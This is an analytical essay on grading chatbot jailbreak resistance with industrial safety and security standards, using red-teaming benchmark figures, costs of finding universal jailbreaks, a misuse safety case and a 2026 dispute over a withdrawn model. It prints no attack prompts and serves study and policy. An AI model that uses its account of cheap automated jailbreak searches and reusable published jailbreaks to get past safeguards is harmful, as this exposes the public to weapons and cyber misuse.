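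In a hypothetical example, 90% of the requests for help with a poison are plain questions, and the safeguards fail on 0.1% of those. Another 9% use jailbreaks copied from the internet, which work 5% of the time. The last 1% come from skilled attackers, who succeed 60% of the time. The PFD is 0.0009 + 0.0045 + 0.006, or about 1.1%. If skilled attackers grow to 5% of the traffic and plain questions shrink to 86%, the PFD rises to about 3.5%, even though the model has not changed. A PFD therefore depends on the users as well as the model, and it is meaningless without a description of those users.

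Jensen, who had spent decades on military systems, objected to Littlewood's argument on roughly these grounds. In combat, he wrote, software failures are irregular, interdependent and competitive, and treating them as a random process loses too much. This objection is serious for jailbreaks, since attackers also compete with defenders. It counts more against a single steady rate than against measuring at all, because one can still record how often a given group of attackers succeeded in a given month, though the figure may not hold in the next. Littlewood was also fairly modest about the simple models, and accepted in the message that they clearly do not apply to every system.

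Such measurements have worked reasonably well where the inputs come from machinery. Littlewood and Strigini cite a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. Measuring failure rates would also show how much the various assurance techniques improve reliability, which Littlewood and Strigini complain people knew little about.

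### What the standard already allows

IEC 61508 contains a short version of this argument. Annex D of Part 7 gives guidelines for judging software by its record of use, and IEC (2000) recommends the annex particularly for existing products such as operating systems and compilers. Under the annex, software built to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation, such as 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence. The current edition, IEC (2010), keeps the annex and labels it "informative", meaning that it is optional guidance.

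Its basic test for an on-demand function has five conditions:

- The test inputs follow the same distribution as demands in real use.
- The test runs are independent of each other with respect to the cause of failure.
- An adequate mechanism detects any failure.
- There are more than 100 test cases.
- None of them fails.

The last condition would disqualify almost any chatbot, but it is only a limit of the annex's table, since ordinary statistics can handle a test with some failures. The first condition is much harder to work around.

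*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a paper meant to replace the annex with something more helpful, requires the distribution of inputs in a new installation to be identical to the distribution in the operating records, not just similar. It gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and which stops the software from performing its safety function. The operating records look excellent because they don't contain that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new installation, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old records. A jailbreak is much like that combination of inputs, except that people deliberately search for it.

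They also require perfect detection of failures, a constant probability of failure, and software that starts each run from a known state. Ladkin reports that aerospace engineers often avoid such statistics altogether because the records are rarely good enough, the assumptions are impractically precise, and the method is easy to misuse. He agrees with all three complaints but thinks the method works for some on-demand functions, such as an emergency reactor shutdown that must succeed 999 times in 1,000. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, is more pessimistic, arguing that engineers know practically nothing about software reliability because hardly anyone does the experiments.

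Still, Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a reliability target for a safety function without requiring anyone to show that the function's software meets the target. They think such demonstrations should be routine.

A hosted chatbot has one large advantage over a reactor shutdown system, which may go years without a real demand. The chatbot's developer sees real requests all day and could draw a test sample from them that would come close to matching the distribution of real use. The weak point is detecting failures in that sample, because the jailbreaks that the classifiers miss are the least likely to be counted. Somebody would have to search for them by other means.

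### One message, one conversation or one campaign

For the storage tank, a demand is an occasion when the liquid would overflow unless the trip worked. For a chatbot, a demand could be a single message, a whole conversation, or a campaign, meaning everything one attacker tries to achieve one goal. The meaning of "one failure in a hundred demands" depends heavily on which of these counts as a demand.

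The earlier arithmetic for repeated attempts has a general form. With a probability p of success on each of n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same calculation can turn a target for whole campaigns into a limit for single attempts. Suppose a regulator wants no more than one campaign in ten to succeed, which is the weakest performance that SIL 1 permits, and assumes 50 independent attempts per campaign. Each attempt may then succeed with a probability of at most 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.2%, which is in the SIL 2 range.

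Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything that software receives between one reset and the next as a single input. By this rule, the conversation is the demand, because a new chat usually starts from the same state as the last one, while the messages within a chat build on each other. But some products remember earlier chats, and an abuse monitor may keep a record of the account. The system then hasn't fully reset between conversations, and the campaign becomes the more natural unit.

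Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. According to Cisco, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The two kinds of test also ranked the models differently, so a buyer who wanted the safer of two models might get a different answer from each. In an earlier study of eight open-weight models (ones that anybody can download), Cisco found success rates two to ten times higher in conversations than with single prompts.

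Campaigns by experts look worse still. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Xander Davies said that jailbreak resistance had improved but that his team had jailbroken every model it tested. If each such campaign counts as one demand, the observed failure rate is 100% and no integrity level applies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also from FAR.AI, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. A single developer's failure rate would not account for those other attempts.

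The kind of harm should determine the unit of the failure target. A single reply can do the damage when the harm is hateful text, so a rate per message is about right. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent needs usable answers to a series of questions and has every reason to keep asking. For that hazard, a rate per message mostly describes how long the attacker must wait, so the target should apply to the whole campaign of questions.

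### Gray Swan's misuse figures

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives a rough idea of how well models resisted misuse in late 2026. Its misuse benchmarks use jailbreak attacks to try to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows three models released that November, with the formula above applied to 50 independent attempts.

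| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

All the single-attempt figures fall in the SIL 1 band, between 1% and 10%. For chemical weapons, Gemini 4 Neon failed about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, yet both would get the same grade. After 50 attempts, an attacker would have roughly an even chance of having beaten Astra and would almost certainly have beaten Neon. On average, an attacker would need 1/p independent attempts to succeed, which is about 71 for Astra and 18 for Neon.

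These calculations depend on what Gray Swan means by an attempt. Gray Swan describes the benchmark figure as the "chance of a break within one attempt" and uses both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so an attempt could be one message or a whole conversation. If it is a conversation, 50 attempts would take the attacker far more work than 50 messages.

The definition is clearer for Gray Swan's Arena, its public red-teaming competitions, where an attempt is one user message. In one set of Arena results, covering 26 models, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages produced a break. Counted by person, 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers got at least one, or about 26%. The same results thus give a failure rate of 2.8% or 26%, depending on the unit. (They sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, so if every message had carried the same independent chance, nearly all of them should have succeeded.)

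The SIL 1 label is also generous, because it applies the low-demand scale's percentages to a popular chatbot, which should be rated on the hourly scale. If attackers made 100 attempts an hour, a 1.4% failure rate would mean 1.4 breaks an hour, while SIL 1 allows about one dangerous failure in 11 years. Not every break would give a poisoner usable help, and the true number of attempts may be much lower than 100 an hour, but neither correction is likely to close a gap of five orders of magnitude. A developer who advertised "SIL 1 against chemical misuse" based on the single-attempt figure would badly mislead people.

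### How MLCommons turns rates into grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, already grades models on measured failures. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced v0.5, the first version of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark grades each system separately on plain and attacked prompts, using the same five grades from Poor to Excellent, based on the share of responses that do not violate the rules. It also reports the system's Resilience Gap.

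Goel and colleagues want companies to act on these results. A developer could set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before release, and a threshold beyond which it must reassess the model or reverse an update. These limits would serve nearly the same purpose as a numerical integrity level.

MLCommons anchors its grades to a reference distribution, which makes them less sensitive to small amounts of noise in the evaluation. It also makes a grade of "Good" depend on the systems chosen for comparison, whereas a SIL band is fixed regardless of how other products perform. A buyer can use a relative grade to pick the better of two models, but a regulator who has decided how many failures society can tolerate needs the underlying rate.

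The 2026 version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, covers eight open-weight systems and eleven hazards, from hate to indiscriminate weapons. Its testers used 24 starting prompts for each hazard and analyzed eleven kinds of attack. They scored responses on whether they legitimized the harm and whether they enabled it. The share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. The increase was largest for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. The three smaller systems had an average increase of about 21 points, though three systems are too few to say much about the effect of size.

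Three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, even if the request was harmless. The automated judges also made errors and tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. A negative gap is therefore hard to interpret. The gap is also a poor target by itself, because a system that fails on 30% of prompts both with and without an attack has a gap of zero.

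The benchmark doesn't support comparing the 18.65% with the SIL table to conclude that these systems fall short of SIL 1. Annex D requires samples that follow the distribution of demands in real use, and neither the prompts nor the attacks do. The testers chose the prompts partly by how the systems responded to them, and chose the attacks to cover the known categories. The tests also covered only single text prompts, not multi-turn attacks or models that use tools. Developers of closed models could run similar tests on samples of their own traffic, which would come closer to a failure rate as the standard defines it.

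A numerical target would also need a companion figure for refusals of legitimate requests. Without one, a developer could meet almost any target by having the model refuse whole subjects, such as chemistry. The MLCommons report notes that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and it recommends reading safety and resilience scores alongside capability scores. Process engineers face a similar problem when a safety system shuts down a healthy plant, which IEC 61508 counts as a safe failure.

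## The case for grading by attacker effort

A model's failure rate depends on who is using it, as in the earlier example of requests about poisons. An attacker searches for requests that make the model fail and can reuse any that work, whereas the liquid level in the storage tank rises and falls regardless of where the trip would fail.

Security engineers therefore tend to grade a system by how much time, money, skill and access an attacker needs to get past it. Two models that are both eventually broken can still get different grades. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Since his team still broke every model, a failure target for whole campaigns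 would have given developers no credit for making an attack take about 40 times as long.

### Four levels of attacker

For security, IEC 61508 refers its readers to the IEC 62443 series, which covers industrial control systems. That series has four security levels (SLs), and each of them describes an attacker:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
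| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

For a chatbot, SL 1 might cover a curious teenager asking about nerve agents, and SL 2 someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum. SL 3 would cover a practiced jailbreaker with a few weeks to spare, and SL 4 a well-funded team. The translation is rough, but with these levels, unlike with a probability, a regulator can argue about which of these people the safeguards should stop.

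Part 3-3 of the series (IEC, 2013) links the levels to lists of requirements. A plant's owner divides the control system into zones and gives each zone a target level based on a risk assessment. The target determines which requirements the design must meet, such as a limit on failed login attempts. A similar measure for language models is banning accounts after repeated suspicious requests. A component is allowed to fall short if another measure makes up for it and the designers document this. As with SILs, the achieved level can differ from the target.

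The levels are defined in terms of the attacker, but the evidence for meeting them is still mostly a checklist. A designer who meets every SL 3 requirement has shown that the system has certain features, but has not shown that a moderately funded specialist would fail to break in, and "moderate" is not quantified.

### Points for an attack

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, comes closer to a measurement. Evaluators attack the product and score how demanding each successful attack was, which the scheme calls attack potential. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists five factors in the score: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Developers use the score to state what kind of attacker they assume, and evaluators use it to decide how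 strong an attack to try.

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives the range of points for four of the factors under the general method:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

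Without counting equipment, an attack that a layman completes in a few days with public information and unlimited access scores 1. One that takes several experts more than six months, with critical inside knowledge and difficult access, scores 48. The lowest-scoring attack that works limits how much resistance anyone can claim for the product, whereas a failure rate averages over easy and hard attacks.

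A public chatbot would lose many of the available points because anyone can reach it at any hour and a laptop is usually enough equipment. Nearly all its resistance would therefore have to come from the time, expertise and knowledge an attack requires. A leaked description of the classifiers would immediately remove the points for knowledge.

### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, who argued for measuring software failure rates, had already considered how to measure security in a similar way. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) complained that the security grades of the day, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, reflected how extensive a system's safeguards were, so nobody could infer from a higher grade that the system would resist attacks better. This complaint applies fairly directly to a checklist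 for SL 3.

Reliability engineers usually measure failures against time. But a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so its age says little about its security. Littlewood and colleagues proposed putting the attacker's effort where time would normally go. Effort in their sense covers money and hours, as well as experience, study beforehand, practice on a different system and even the size of a bribe. If E is the effort that the next breach requires, the security function is:

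R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the chance that the system survives an attack of effort e. Suppose 20 similar red teamers each spend up to 40 hours on a model, and five succeed within 10 hours and a total of 12 within 40. Then R(10) is about 0.75 and R(40) is about 0.40. A target could specify either number.

The shape of the curve is harder to predict than for parts that wear out. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as those run out, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might cancel out, but left that to experiment. They also allowed that R(e) may never reach zero, in which case even unlimited effort might not succeed.

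Effort is hard to measure. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments on how to measure the effort behind attacks and the reward from them. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* describes effort as a rather complex variable that would combine education, skill, resources, computer time and working hours. Working hours, for example, would need some conversion before an expert's could be compared with a novice's.

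Even with a perfect curve, a developer could not estimate how likely a breach is next year without also knowing how much effort attackers will put in over the year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left that amount out of their analysis, partly because it depends so heavily on the environment.

### From red-team hours to annual risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) attempt both parts for a hypothetical AI developer. They consider one kind of attacker, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

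First, specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). For each red teamer, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

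Account bans would make the curves erratic, so the developer doesn't ban red teamers during the main test. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their clocks. The amount added depends on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

The next step is to work out how the delay affects a novice's chance of success. Let r be the number of requests the novice has had answered, Q the number per day that the novice would make if there were no safeguards, and E(r) the total time that evading the safeguards takes for r requests. With p(t) for the chance of success after time t:

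p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q

In other words, the novice gets just as far with r answered requests, only later. Some novices will have given up by then. The annual risk is:

Risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over how long different novices are willing to keep going. The developer calculates this risk once with the safeguarded model deployed and once without the model. The difference is the model's uplift, and the model passes if the uplift is below a threshold the developer set in advance.

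In an invented example, novices make ten attempts a year, and each success would do $1 billion of damage. For every day of useful work, a novice needs another day to evade the safeguards, so a novice gets as far in 90 days with safeguards as in 45 days without them.

| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguarded model |
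|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | 0.35% | 2.5% | 0.76% |
| Expected damage per year | | $35 million | $250 million | $76 million |

The uplift is $41 million a year with safeguards and $215 million without them. If the threshold is $50 million, the developer can release the model with safeguards but not without them. If there were twenty attempts a year instead of ten, the uplift with safeguards would be $82 million, which is above the threshold. So the decision depends as much on an expert's guess about how many people will try as on careful measurements of the safeguards.

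### One month to respond

Resistance can fall after release, when far more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing throughout deployment. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

They call the choice of one month arbitrary but test it with a simulation. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the annualized risk took three months to cross the threshold, because even an unhindered novice needs a long time to finish. One month was therefore short enough. It would be much too long if the jailbreak let somebody do the damage within a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question.

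The calculation of annual risk rests on six assumptions:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- A fixed number of attempts occur each year, evenly spread.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards do not change which requests novices make, or in what order.
- Novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing much from more.

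Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This seems manageable for the last assumption, since the developer can choose a high number of daily requests. It is harder for the assumption that attempts are independent, because one posted jailbreak helps everybody at once, and news of it might tempt people who would never otherwise have tried. The simulation includes the shared jailbreak but holds the rate of attempts constant, so making it conservative requires guessing how many more attempts the news would prompt.

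They describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still prefer it to having no model. That seems right as long as the estimate isn't close to the threshold. If the estimate is a hundredth of the threshold, doubling the number of attempts doesn't change which side of the threshold it falls on.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI has since measured attacker effort on real models in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of July 2026 against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They used 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, each combining mostly public techniques. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer specified the other 500.

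Each candidate jailbreak was first tested on eight harmful requests in a domain, then on 24 new ones, and was dropped if it failed on more than half at either stage. The rest were tested on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of those.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
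|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random candidates worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's success rate was about 26 times the rate for random candidates. A dollar price therefore means little without a description of the attacker, which IEC 62443 provides.

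The costs of $58 and $278 are the money spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They multiplied the price of a query by the number of queries needed to test a candidate and by the number of candidates an attacker would try, with a correction for jailbreaks that are close variants of each other. The estimates ranged by domain from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

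Those ranges leave out biological threats, for which no candidate was universal on either model. A single grade for "Grok 4.5" would hide this, much as a single SIL for a whole refinery would hide differences between its safety functions. The ranking of the models stayed the same however Timm and colleagues varied the calculation, but the ranking of domains changed. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found. Yet cyber was the most expensive of the four breakable domains by the estimated cost of a first jailbreak. The dollar figures are good enough to separate $58 from many thousands, but I wouldn't use them to set a regulatory boundary between $100 and $200.

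### Where the $14,000 comes from

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues could give only a lower bound of about $14,200, which they derived using the rule of three. If a share p of all possible candidates works, N random candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 1,000 failures, for example, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 333 tries on average. Multiplying such a minimum by the cost of testing a candidate gives the bound.

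The bound is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which the search found nothing, including biological threats on Grok 4.5. It mainly reflects how long the testers searched. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher bound for the same model. It is also a bound on the average, so an attacker could succeed sooner. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one.

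The choice of attacks matters more. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance and left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the strongest models. They also did not tune the expert's candidates to any one model. In a sample that people had checked, their automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only about 2% of the failures. Somebody with better methods might therefore break Claude Fable 5 for less than $14,200. But that figure covers only queries, so an attacker without FAR.AI's software would first have to build something similar.

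FAR.AI takes a similar approach with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which calls for reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards. These should prevent any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds from reliably getting operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already use the necessary defenses in their products, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. A model may still be insecure even if it passes. In IEC 62443 terms, passing is roughly evidence for SL 2, since the test mostly represents attackers with simple means and little money.

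### When somebody else has done the work

Effort is a flawed measure because one person can do the work for everyone. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and a thousand people use it, the average cost is $14.20 per person. If the finder posts it online, everyone else pays nothing.

Littlewood and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that an attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords can sell that knowledge to another, and that some vulnerabilities allow many breaches with little effort after the first. To account for this, evaluators using the smartcard version of Common Criteria score an attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), the guide to this scoring, mentions the case of a script published on the internet. But evaluators then add the two scores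 together.

For elapsed time, GlobalPlatform gives 1 to 6 points for finding an attack and 3 to 10 for repeating it. An attack that takes more than four months to find and less than a day to repeat gets 6 + 3 = 9 points. One that takes less than a day to find and more than four months to repeat gets 1 + 10 = 11. Such close scores may be tolerable for smartcards, since an attacker often needs the physical card each time. For a chatbot, the attack that is slow to find but quick to repeat is far worse, because once one person has found it, anyone can repeat it within a day. Adding the scores would credit the model for the finder's effort even after that effort had stopped protecting anybody. A grade for misuse resistance would need to keep the two scores separate.

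GlobalPlatform's slides make a related comparison between smartcards and connected devices. For connected devices, "scaling of attacks is catastrophic", but they often get regular patches, which smartcards often cannot. A hosted model is like a connected device in both respects. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks and lets red teamers search the internet and black markets for them. It even buys jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Under these conditions, the effort of finding a jailbreak provides protection for as long as the developer takes to notice and repair it. In the invented example above, a free jailbreak that nobody repaired would eventually raise the uplift from $41 million back to $215 million.

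Repairs may not last, however. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, so they built new versions that used the same mechanisms, and many of those worked. Automation makes new versions cheaper to produce. Their random search found a universal jailbreak for every $58 spent on Grok 4.5, without an expert to steer it. A grade based on expert hours would go out of date as programs took over the experts' work, although developers can use the same programs to find jailbreaks first. Developers cannot repair a model that people have already downloaded, so once someone finds a jailbreak for it, others can reuse that jailbreak without repeating the effort.

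Poorly protected models can also distort the grades of other models. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with a developer's model to the baseline risk without it. If novices can already get the same help from a competitor's model for $58, the baseline is high and a second unprotected model adds little to it, so the second developer could pass with poor safeguards. A regulator using this method would have to calculate the baseline as if competitors' models were unavailable, or each badly protected model would make it easier for the next one to qualify.

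## The case for allowing no jailbreaks

A standard based on the resources an attacker needs, like one based on a failure rate, assumes that some attacks will succeed. But in June 2026, US officials reportedly demanded that Claude Fable 5 be impossible to jailbreak before Anthropic could release it again. A government order over one reported jailbreak had led the company to withdraw the model three days after its public release.

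### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 came out on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic said at launch, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer Fable users' requests on some sensitive topics. Fable's safeguards mattered a lot because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

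On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from unnamed sources on both sides. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat. Early that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or a second model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

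On June 17, WIRED reported the condition for Fable's return. According to Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, WIRED learned that White House officials told Anthropic directly to make the model completely unjailbreakable. Park's account is second-hand and treats Fable as a model still awaiting its first release, so its exact wording deserves little weight.

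On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. He lifted the license requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, and it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

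Officials settled for much less than they had asked for in mid-June, whatever the exact request was. The new classifier still occasionally misses the known technique, and Anthropic continued to say openly that people would find other jailbreaks. In practice, the government required Anthropic to fix one reported fault and let a government body check the fix.

### What each side said

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military uses the models enabled, and that the order nevertheless covered foreign nationals of every country. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*,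 asked why it was acceptable for Americans to use models dangerous enough to withhold from allies.

In a simpler account, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had learned of a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that he also said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the issue so that Fable could return. The demand he described, to fix one jailbreak, is better documented than the demand to fix all of them.

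Officials also disagreed, at least in emphasis, about the evidence. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

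A more dramatic claim circulated at the same time, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the corrections in *The Once and Future Fable 4*. Authorized red teams had run those tests from inside the classified networks, so the results were evidence of what the model could do with few safeguards, not of how well Fable's safeguards worked.

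Anthropic's first reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. The company also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

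Amazon said little on the record beyond telling Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, called the government's response "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked for help that ordinary defenders need. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions.

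This evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question, though Anthropic ran the comparison with other models and chose the reviewer. Its account fits less well with the list it published after the redeployment, alongside a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. The list sets out what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, and it includes exploit development. So at least one output in Amazon's report seems to be something Anthropic meant to block, even if a much weaker model would have written the same code.

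### Why someone might insist on zero

The Amazon jailbreak was a poor test case for a rule allowing no jailbreaks, because it gave attackers little. The argument for the rule is much stronger if the jailbreak is universal and the model can do something nothing else can.

Once someone posts a universal jailbreak, anyone can reuse it, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company also reports that without safeguards the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere. A low average failure rate is little reassurance if a single published jailbreak can make that help available to anyone who wants it.

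The harm may also be irreversible. A plant learns from small overflows and adjusts. Nobody can recall a pathogen or take back knowledge of how to make one. Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to hacking. He rejects the argument that cyberattacks cost only a small fraction of what information technology earns, because if security failed completely the technology would be worth little or nothing. He also rejects waiting for evidence of a specific plot, since the evidence may be the attack itself. (He still called the June order a fiasco, and expected that Anthropic's combined safeguards made releasing Fable safer than withholding it.)

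Finally, Anthropic chose to release the model publicly, although it already had a restricted version for vetted organizations and expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak for the public one. It earned the revenue while other people carried part of the risk. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes Sacks's complaint that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." IEC 61508 bases tolerable risk on the values of society, and it is fair to ask why a developer should decide how many universal jailbreaks society can tolerate.

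These arguments support a very strict limit on jailbreaks, but not a limit of zero. If a jailbreak could cause $1 trillion of damage, a one in 10,000 chance of it each year would cost $100 million a year on average. A regulator could reasonably call that too much and require a chance of at most one in ten million. To justify a limit of zero, the regulator would have to treat the damage as infinite. By the same reasoning, it would also have to ban every existing model with any chance of contributing to that damage, along with many chemistry textbooks.

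The June order also showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within about five hours, soon enough to cut off help for all but the fastest attacks.

"No jailbreaks" can also mean several different rules, and people on both sides moved between them:

| Rule | What can testers establish? | Fable 5 on June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak of any kind exists | Only that a model breaks the rule | Broke it |
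| Developers repair every known jailbreak | Whether a reported technique still works | Broke it until the new classifier |
| No known universal jailbreak exists | Whether a reported technique passes an agreed threshold | Met it |

The WIRED report corresponds to the first rule and Sacks's public complaint to the second. Even the second rule needs an acceptable failure rate, because a fix that works in 99% of cases still lets the technique succeed in the other 1%.

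### Would the rule stop every release?

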